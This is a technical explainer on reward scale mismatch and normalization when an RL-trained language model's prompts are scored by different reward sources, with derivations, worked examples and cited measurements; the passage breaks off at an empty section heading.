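# Reward scale mismatch and normalization when prompts are routed to different reward sources

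## How several reward sources train one language model

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually want it to do several things, such as answer ordinary questions well and refuse dangerous requests. They collect prompts for each purpose and score the model's responses with a tool that suits the prompt, such as a classifier that estimates whether a response is safe or a program that compares a final answer with the known solution. Reward scale mismatch occurs when these tools score on different scales. For example, one tool's scores may run from 0 to 1 while another's run from −5 to 10. The training algorithm treats all the scores alike, so the more widely spread ones generally have a larger effect on the model, and developers can end up with priorities they didn't choose. Normalization is the general name for remedies that rescale the scores, or quantities computed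 from them, before they affect the model.

### The training loop

When this kind of training starts, the model can already hold a conversation. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers call this distribution a *policy* and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

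*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch. A *reward source*, meaning anything that scores responses during training, gives each response a number. The training code subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the score to expect on that prompt, to get the response's *advantage*. It then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable. The next batch starts from the updated policy.

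Suppose four responses to a question about removing a wine stain score 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the baseline is their average, 3, the advantages are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The update lowers the probability of the two weaker responses and raises that of the two stronger ones, and it weights the responses that scored 1 and 5 twice as heavily as the other two.

### The policy gradient

The aim of the loop is to raise the average score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To do that, the code needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to move the parameters so that the average rises fastest. The parameters affect the average only by changing which responses the policy produces, so it is the probabilities that need differentiating. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns the result back into an average over sampled responses.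 For a single prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the score gives the usual form of the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$$

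The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is a scalar that multiplies this term. Its sign determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the update.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the baseline's total contribution is $b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. This holds for any baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. If every score is positive and there is no baseline, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled response, good or bad, and the differences between responses only emerge after a great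 many samples.

In practice the code averages over a batch of $N$ responses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Prompts of every kind go into this one sum and adjust the same parameters. The formula has no term for the source of a score, so an advantage of 2 multiplies the gradient by 2 whether a safety classifier or a unit test produced it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes several training methods in this same form. One of the main ways they differ is in the "gradient coefficient", the number that multiplies the gradient after the algorithm has processed the reward.

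### Where the baseline comes from

Two algorithms account for much of the practice, and they get their advantages differently.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from each point in a response. That prediction is the baseline, so every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own advantage. PPO also clips its updates, so the gradient for a token drops to zero once the token's probability has moved a set distance in the desired direction.

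Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value function. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, takes the group's average score as the baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in a response then shares that response's advantage.

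GRPO does without a value function largely for practical reasons. A value function is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes extra memory and computation, and it is hard to train when the score arrives only at the last token. In exchange, GRPO needs many responses per prompt; the *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64. Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate choice from using a group average, and it affects scale considerably. In the wine-stain example the standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages shrink from ±2 and ±1 to about ±1.26 and ±0.63. In small groups, the convention for computing the standard deviation also matters. If the code divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, the standard deviation becomes 1.83 and the largest advantage 1.10. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the things the estimate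 depends on.

### The KL penalty

No reward source measures exactly what its developer wants, and hard optimization against an imperfect score tends to produce text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and a profusion of special characters. The standard precaution is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy away from a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

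$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so it affects the advantages. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so the advantages don't include it.

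Lambert derives the policy that would maximize the penalized objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Only the ratio of the score to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless one knows the units of the score. Lambert reports that many developers who train on verifiable problems such as mathematics now turn the penalty off.

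### Four kinds of reward source

The oldest of the common sources for chat models is a reward model that developers train on pairwise comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, to the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

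A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance. The scores can be any real number.

For a safety classifier, annotators label individual responses as safe or unsafe, and training moves the network's output towards 1 on safe examples and towards 0 on unsafe ones. The classifier returns an estimated probability, so its scores lie between 0 and 1. Some developers use the opposite convention, where 1 means unsafe, and flip the sign of the score. Lambert describes a similar method for training networks to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

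A judge is a general-purpose language model that developers prompt to grade responses, and the prompt sets the range of scores. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, had GPT-5 grade responses from 0 to 10 when they evaluated their models. Judges increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria that they check one at a time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks that have no single correct answer, though the reward is then only as good as the judge. The verdicts on the criteria must be combined into one number, and its range can vary from prompt to prompt. One rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reproduces asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. If a developer added up the weights, twenty criteria worth five points each would allow a score of 100,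 while seven criteria worth two points each would allow a score of 14. Many developers therefore divide by the maximum, which puts the score in a range of 0 to 1 or close to it.

Another reward source is the rule check, a program that compares a final answer with the solution or runs code against tests. *RLFR* (2025) defines the usual version as a verifier that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. Such a check is hard to fool but coarse, because a derivation with one slip at the end scores the same as nonsense. If every prompt has such a check, developers may not need any other source. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on rule checks alone and gives as one reason that the noise in a learned reward model could dominate the gradient.

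The boundaries between reward sources are not strict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hybrids that run tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety.

### Routing

Most general-purpose assistants receive too wide a range of prompts for one reward source to score well. A rule check has nothing to compare a poem with, and a safety classifier gives a correct and an incorrect cake recipe about the same score. Developers therefore use *routing*, which means sorting prompts into categories and choosing a reward source for each category. Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, was an early case. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes conflict.

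Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. When one well-regarded reward model scored everything, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. With their own routing system, in which a language model picks or builds a scoring tool for each query, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 73.6%. Routing had a much smaller advantage on a benchmark that tests only whether a reward source can identify the better response, with 90.4% accuracy against 87.2% for the best single model.

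As a comparison, they also set up a routed system by hand. It used 0-or-1 checks for mathematics and code, a blended score for translation with components on a 0-to-1 scale, and a pairwise-trained reward model for chat. Training with this system raised GSM8K accuracy from 32.0% to 95.3% on Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 60.5% to 42.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, even though the reward for mathematics prompts came from an exact check of the answer. The comparison does not isolate the scale of the scores as the cause, but it does suggest that a suitable source for each category is not enough to make a mixture work.

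Routing can also adjust the weights of several rewards instead of selecting just one. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator from Tencent's WeChat, describes "category-aware reward routing", in which a prompt's labels determine how much weight each reward receives. Text rendering gets more weight for typography prompts, while aesthetics and the absence of deformities get more for portrait prompts. According to the report, this is partly meant to keep a single reward from dominating the mixture.

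### An example with two sources

Suppose a developer trains a chat model on two categories of prompt in equal numbers. Half are harmful requests, and a safety classifier scores the responses. The other half are ordinary requests, and the source is a helpfulness reward model trained on pairwise comparisons. Before the run starts, the developer samples several responses to each prompt and finds the following:

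| | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward source | Safety classifier | Helpfulness reward model |
| Possible scores | 0 to 1 | Any real number |
| Mean score | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Within-prompt spread | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Between-prompt spread | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The *within-prompt spread* is the standard deviation of the scores among several responses to the same prompt. Two responses to a request for help picking a neighbour's lock might score 0.7 and 0.9, while two drafts of the same wedding toast might score 1 and 5. The *between-prompt spread* is the standard deviation of average scores across prompts in the same category. Some harmful requests are so blatant that nearly every response is a refusal and the average is close to 1, while subtler ones may average 0.6. Among ordinary requests, an easy factual question might average 4.5 and an obscure one 1.5.

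The developer split the prompts evenly so that harmlessness and helpfulness would count equally, but they may not. A baseline fitted to each prompt removes the difference in means and leaves the within-prompt spreads at 0.1 and 2.0. Whether that difference in spread carries over into the advantages depends on how the algorithm computes them from the scores.

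## Why scores from different sources cannot be compared

In the example, the helpfulness scores spread 20 times as widely within a prompt as the safety scores. This factor depends both on how much the responses differ in quality and on how the developer built the two sources, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects. Two drafts of a wedding toast therefore may not differ in quality 20 times as much as two replies about a neighbour's lock.

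### Shift, scale, shape and reliability

For a given source and prompt, one can write the score of a response as

$$r(x,y) = m(x) + s(x)\,z(x,y)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average score for the prompt, $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, and $z(x,y)$ is how many standard deviations the response's score is above or below the average. Two sources differ in *shift* if their zero points differ, which affects $m$. They differ in *scale* if the same improvement in a response adds more points in one than in the other, which affects $s$. They differ in *shape* if the values of $z$ have different distributions. For example, a rule check produces only two values, while a reward model's scores may have a long tail.

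*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If a score is the sum of quality $q$ and unrelated noise $\varepsilon$, the reliability is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Two sources can have the same mean, spread and shape even though one has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.3.

Adding a constant corrects a difference in offset, and multiplying by a constant corrects a difference in scale, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. That conversion works because both scales measure temperature, and anyone can check it by putting two thermometers in the same water. There is no similar check for the scores of a safety classifier and a helpfulness reward model, because nobody knows how much safety equals a given amount of helpfulness.

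Combining rewards for correctness, instruction following, human preference and length often makes training unstable, according to *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026), a report on training the language model LongCat-Flash. The report attributes the instability to differences in the rewards' scale and shape, and to correlations among the rewards.

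### What the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined

The Bradley–Terry model starts from the assumption that every item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. As Lambert explains, writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into the sigmoid of a difference in scores. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the negative log-probability of the annotators' choices, where $y^+$ is the response they preferred and $y^-$ the other one:

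$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The difference inside the sigmoid is the *margin* between the two responses. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Now add to every score an amount $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

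$$\big[r(x,y^+) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels and the loss stays the same. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only differences between rewards can be interpreted as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred to the other.

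In the example, responses to an easy factual question averaged 4.5 and responses to an obscure one averaged 1.5. Subtracting 3 from every score on the easy question and adding 3 to every score on the obscure one would swap the averages and fit the annotators' choices equally well. The comparisons therefore do not determine the between-prompt spread of 1.5. The particular averages a trained network produces come from its starting weights and the way it generalizes.

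Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the median or minimum of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own $C(x)$. They add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to $\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$, which pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. For a single pair, this fixes the shift without changing the margin, because the original loss depends only on the difference between the scores. The penalty also pulls the averages for easy and obscure questions towards the same value. This gives the models a common zero point but provides no way to tell which prompt received the better answers.

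### Where the unit of a reward model comes from

The loss depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the margins and changes the predicted probabilities. The loss therefore fixes a unit, in which a margin of 1 should correspond to log-odds of 1. But the same margin can reflect different things about the responses and the annotators.

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first. For a margin $m$, the average loss and its derivative are

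$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, so $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 90 of 100 annotators in one preference set prefer a polite refusal to a dangerous answer, the best-fitting margin is $\log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$. If 65 of 100 in another set prefer one wedding toast to another, the best-fitting margin is $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$, about 3.5 times smaller.

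The toasts may really be closer in quality. But annotators may also disagree more about toasts because tastes vary, or because the task is harder. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses a version of the preference model with an extra parameter, the inverse temperature $\beta$, which sets how consistently people choose the better option:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

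Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same probabilities, so choices alone can't determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. The usual Bradley–Terry loss sets $\beta = 1$, so the scale of the learned rewards depends on how consistently the annotators choose. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares fitting one such model across different domains to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. A strong poker player loses many more individual games through luck than a strong chess player, so the same gap in rating points would represent different gaps in skill.

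Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), specially trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of responses as better, worse or equal, and the two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of them.

The length of training matters most when annotators agree completely. If $p = 1$, the derivative is always negative, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and there is no best value. If gradient descent adjusts the margin directly, starting from zero and taking small steps, then after total training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size) the margin satisfies

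$$m + e^m = 1 + t$$

At $t = 10$ the margin is 2.18, and at $t = 100$ it is 4.57. Real networks share parameters across many pairs, so they don't follow this curve exactly, but many preference sets have only one label per pair, which the loss treats as unanimous. Training length differs between types of reward model. *RewardBench* (2024) notes that developers commonly train ordinary reward models for one pass through the data. They usually make more than one pass with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on the comparisons and derives a reward from its probabilities.

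Regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values, also changes the unit. Adding a penalty of $0.05m^2$ lowers the best margins from 2.20 to 1.24 in the first set and from 0.62 to 0.43 in the second. The larger margin shrinks by a larger proportion, so the ratio between the two also falls, from 3.5 to 2.9.

Trained reward models don't always follow the 90% and 65% pattern. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they gave disputed pairs margins similar to those of high-agreement pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label. In such a model, a margin of 2 is weak evidence that 88% of people would agree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that adding noise to the preference labels made reward models' probabilities better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the models were right. The noise may limit overconfidence. Flipping one label in ten at random turns a unanimous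 preference into a 90% one, which lowers the margin that best fits the labels from infinity to 2.20.

### Probabilities, ratings and checks

A safety classifier is trained on labels for individual responses, so a score of 0.8 means the same thing on every prompt. This isn't true of a reward model trained on pairs of responses, because adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt doesn't change its training loss. Wang and colleagues draw this contrast between the two kinds of model.

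Converting the classifier's probability to log-odds, which turns 0.8 into 1.39, does not make the two sources comparable, because their log-odds describe different events. A unit on the classifier's scale concerns the odds that a response counts as safe, while a unit on the reward model's scale concerns the odds that someone prefers it to another response. The conversion also changes the relative size of steps. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70.

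Judge ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal: a 9 is better than an 8, but the step from 8 to 9 need not equal the step from 5 to 6. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, that allows for this. In that model, the odds of a rating of $k$ rather than $k-1$ are

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \exp(\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k)$$

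where $\theta$ is the ability of the system that wrote the response, $\delta$ the difficulty of the item, $\alpha$ the severity of the judge and $\tau_k$ the threshold for reaching $k$. The thresholds can have any spacing. Ignoring this can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose one policy's two responses get 4 and 9, and another's both get 6. The first policy leads by 6.5 to 6. If the step from 6 to 9 is really only half as large as the numbers imply, the 9 should count as 7.5, and the first policy trails with an average of 5.75.

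Judges also use the same range differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that no judge reproduced human workers' distribution of ratings, and that a Llama judge gave almost everything an 8.

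The numerical scale a judge is told to use can also affect its scores, even after normalization. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had judges rate the same material on several scales, then normalized the results and compared them with a five-point reference scale. With a 0-to-100 scale, 5.0% of scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 24.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, differed from the reference by more than 10 points. The ranking of responses may be more stable than their scores. For the GPT-OSS judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, changing the prompt changed the score scale, but the rankings under different prompts had correlations above 0.9.

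Ratings are also often unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating. Good and bad responses both tended to score near the top, so even small inconsistencies could hide the difference between them. Human ratings can vary more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators gave the same score on a 1-to-5 scale only 52.2% of the time, even with a rubric, a reference answer and 30 minutes of training.

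The two values of a rule check have a clear meaning, but their spread depends on the policy. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026), a paper on choosing training problems, notes that if the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a score of 0 or 1 has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.14 when it succeeds 98% of the time, so it changes as the policy learns. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doubles the standard deviation, although the check provides the same information.

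### Measured score distributions

Yan and colleagues trained reward models from five language models and measured their scores. They computed means and variances on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with preference labels, to put the models on a common scale. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model scored the preferred response higher. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the standard deviation after mapping each model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1.

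| Base model | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Standard deviation on 0–1 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa3 8B | −14.7 | 15.6 | −0.03 | 4.53 | 78.9% | 0.149 |
| Baichuan2 13B | −13.1 | 10.6 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 86.8% | 0.114 |
| Baichuan2 33B | −7.1 | 7.1 | 0.57 | 2.60 | 91.7% | 0.183 |
| Qwen2 72B | −10.1 | 16.6 | −0.98 | 3.13 | 93.4% | 0.117 |
| Baichuan2 177B | −6.7 | 14.2 | 6.70 | 2.84 | 95.0% | 0.136 |

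The least accurate model had the widest spread, so a wide spread does not show that a source distinguishes good responses from bad ones well. These standard deviations combine variation within prompts and between prompts, and the between-prompt variation includes the arbitrary $C(x)$.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Across the tokens that all the models shared, mean scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6 and variances from less than 0.001 to 12.0, so the largest standard deviation was more than 100 times the smallest. Two releases of a Skywork reward model with the same base model and size had standard deviations of 3.46 and 1.01, so switching from one to the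 other could change the scale by a factor of more than three even if the prompts stayed the same. One-token answers are artificial, and the ratios could differ for ordinary responses.

The distributions also varied in shape. All ten had a positive skew, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring much higher, but the skewness ranged from 0.07 to 1.76. For more realistic responses, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that a reward model's scores need not follow a bell curve, even one with the same mean and variance. Shape can also differ within a single source. *InfAlign* (2024) plotted one helpfulness reward model's scores against their ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and the relation differed from prompt to prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025) avoids comparing raw scores across reward models because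 their ranges may be very different and hard to discern, and it uses ranks within each prompt for one of its analyses.

### Mapping every score to the range from 0 to 1

An obvious response is to put every source on the same range:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

McKenzie and colleagues suggest this formula for the signal that selects training problems, which is separate from the reward that trains the policy. Applied to rewards, it makes the endpoints equal but does little to control how much scores vary between them. In Yan and colleagues' data, the largest standard deviation is 1.75 times the smallest before the mapping and 1.60 times afterwards. The 33B model goes from the smallest standard deviation to the largest because its most extreme scores were closer together.

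Those extremes may come from only two responses. Suppose the helpfulness scores in the running example run from −7 to 13. Mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 divides the within-prompt spread of 2.0 by 20 and gives 0.1, which happens to match the safety classifier's spread. If one unusual response then scores 33, the score range doubles to 40 and the mapped spread falls to 0.05, although no other response has changed.

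The same problem arises when every source scores from 0 to 1. *GoLongRL* (2026) describes training on long documents with several measures, including exact match, which is either 0 or 1, and F1 and ROUGE-L, which give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. These measures have different variances, and the ones that vary more can dominate training unless the algorithm corrects for it. In *QUEST* (2026), a judge scored reports on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score was near 1 in about half of all cases. The developers then tried using the same three numbers to score each report as a loss, tie or win against one by a stronger model. Almost every report lost, so the scores fell towards 0.

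Developers could equalize the spreads by dividing each source's scores by their standard deviation, but the sources' reliability would still differ. If a score is quality plus unrelated noise, the best linear estimate of a response's distance above average in quality is its distance above average in score multiplied by the source's reliability, $\rho$. After the division, a score one point above average implies an expected quality 0.9 points above average if the source's reliability is 0.9, but only 0.3 points above average if it is 0.3.

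## How a difference in scale becomes a difference in weight

The policy gradient multiplies a category's share of the prompts by the scale of its scores, so changing either by the same factor has the same average effect.

### Scale and prompt share are interchangeable

Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts in category $k$, $D_k$ the distribution of those prompts and $r_k$ the reward source. Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the objective is a weighted average over categories:

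$$J(\theta) = \sum_k w_k J_k(\theta), \qquad J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k w_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r_k(x,y) - b(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Now multiply every score in category 1 by a positive constant $c$. The baseline contributes nothing on average, whatever its value, so the constant moves outside the expectation and $g_1$ becomes $c\,g_1$. The category's contribution to the total is then

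$$w_1\,(c\,g_1) = (c\,w_1)\,g_1$$

The left side is the original share of prompts with rescaled scores. The right side is the original scores with $c$ times the share. Shares must add up to 1, so if each category has its own factor $c_k$, it helps to divide by the total:

$$\sum_k w_k c_k\, g_k = C \sum_k \frac{w_k c_k}{C}\, g_k, \qquad C = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

The sum on the right is the gradient for a dataset in which category $k$ has share $w_k c_k / C$, and the factor $C$ changes only the gradient's length. With two equal categories, multiplying one category's scores by 20 has the same effect on the gradient's direction as changing the split from 50:50 to about 95:5.

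Multiplying a category's scores by 20 gives it exactly the same weight in the average gradient as drawing 20 times as many of its prompts, but adds more noise. Scaling the scores multiplies the standard deviation of the category's contribution by 20. Drawing more prompts multiplies that standard deviation by only about 4.5, the square root of 20, because independent errors partly cancel.

### The size of each category's gradient

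This result describes what happens when a developer changes a scale. Comparing two sources as they stand requires an estimate of how long each $g_k$ is, and an appendix to *GoLongRL* provides one. It starts with a single prompt, whose gradient is an average over responses. The squared length of an average vector cannot exceed the average squared length, so

$$\|g(x)\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}_y\big[(r(x,y) - m(x))^2\, \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]$$

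where $m(x)$ is the prompt's average score. The appendix then assumes that the length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ varies little compared with the deviation of the score from its mean. If that length is roughly a constant $L$, the right side becomes $L^2 s(x)^2$, where $s(x)$ is the within-prompt spread. Applying the same inequality to the average over prompts gives

$$\|g_k\| \lesssim L\, S_k, \qquad S_k = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[s(x)^2\big]}$$

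The quantity $S_k$ is the root mean square of the within-prompt spreads in the category. This is an upper limit, and the actual gradient is shorter if different responses or prompts push the parameters in opposing directions. A comparison between categories therefore needs two more assumptions: that $L$ is the same in each, and that each gradient falls short of its limit by the same proportion. Under those assumptions, a category's *effective weight*, its share of the total training push, is

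$$W_k = \frac{w_k S_k}{\sum_j w_j S_j}$$

In the running example, the shares are equal and the spreads are 0.1 and 2.0. If these spreads are the same on every prompt, the safety category's effective weight is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 2.0} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

The helpfulness category supplies the other 95.2%. To equalize the two shares without changing any scores, the developer would need 20 harmful requests for every ordinary one.

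The formula applies to algorithms that subtract a baseline but do not divide by the spread, such as Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Standard GRPO divides each prompt's deviations by $s(x)$, which removes this source of inequality but changes the balance among prompts.

The imbalance depends on the spread of scores within each prompt. *GoLongRL* explains in its appendix that the variance of all scores in a category also includes the variance between prompts, which reflects their difficulty. In the running example, the overall standard deviations are $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.22$ for safety and $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ for helpfulness. Their ratio is 11, so a developer who looked only at a histogram of all the scores would underestimate the imbalance by almost half.

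### Which kinds of source dominate

Reports disagree about which sources have the larger spread. According to *GoLongRL*, measures that give partial credit, such as F1, produce larger gradients than all-or-nothing ones such as exact match. *OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern for a model trained on images and video. Without division by the spread, sparse rewards such as those for mathematics dominate, and dense rewards with a small range, such as the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, receive too little weight.

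The formula is consistent with both. A binary check with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1 with that mean, so at the same mean score on a prompt it has at least as much spread as a partial-credit measure. But it has no spread when the policy always succeeds or always fails. In the *GoLongRL* training data, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the problems on every attempt and 11% on none. A category with binary checks on many such problems could have a smaller $S_k$ than one with partial credit, so which type of category has the larger $S_k$ depends on the policy as well as on the type of score.

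### Tests of the prediction

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the effect of reward scale in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* by training a single agent on 57 Atari games, whose point systems differ enormously. With rewards clipped to a fixed range, a common precaution, a standard agent reached a median score of 59.7%, where 100% is human performance. With the original points, it reached 0.3%. A version that rescaled the learning updates using separate statistics for each game reached 107.0% on the original points, so one agent could learn the games together. The scale of the points also affected the agent's value function, so the fall to 0.3% does not isolate the effect on the policy gradient.

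In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) provide a direct check of the assumption that $L$ is the same across categories. They trained three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, drawing prompts from each task with equal probability. The gradients differed between tasks even though GRPO had divided by the within-prompt spread. In one run, the squared gradient length for programming problems was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In another, the squared length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long. The average size of the advantages tracked gradient length within a task but not across tasks.

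The figure of 1/21 is therefore an estimate and could be far off. If safety prompts produced gradients 5.7 times as long as ordinary prompts for the same spread, their effective weight would be about 22%. If ordinary prompts produced the longer gradients instead, it would be 0.9%. The result about multiplying by a constant does not depend on $L$, so doubling the safety scores doubles the safety prompts' contribution in either case.

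Wu and colleagues found no relation across tasks between the size of the gradient and how much the policy had to learn, so large gradients can't be assumed harmless. Programming had the largest gradients in its run and one of the smallest improvements in reward. When the researchers drew more prompts from tasks with larger gradients, average accuracy was lower than with equal sampling in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. A category's effective weight measures how strongly it influences the parameter updates, which can differ greatly from how much the policy improves on that category.

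### A shift matters only if prompts share a baseline

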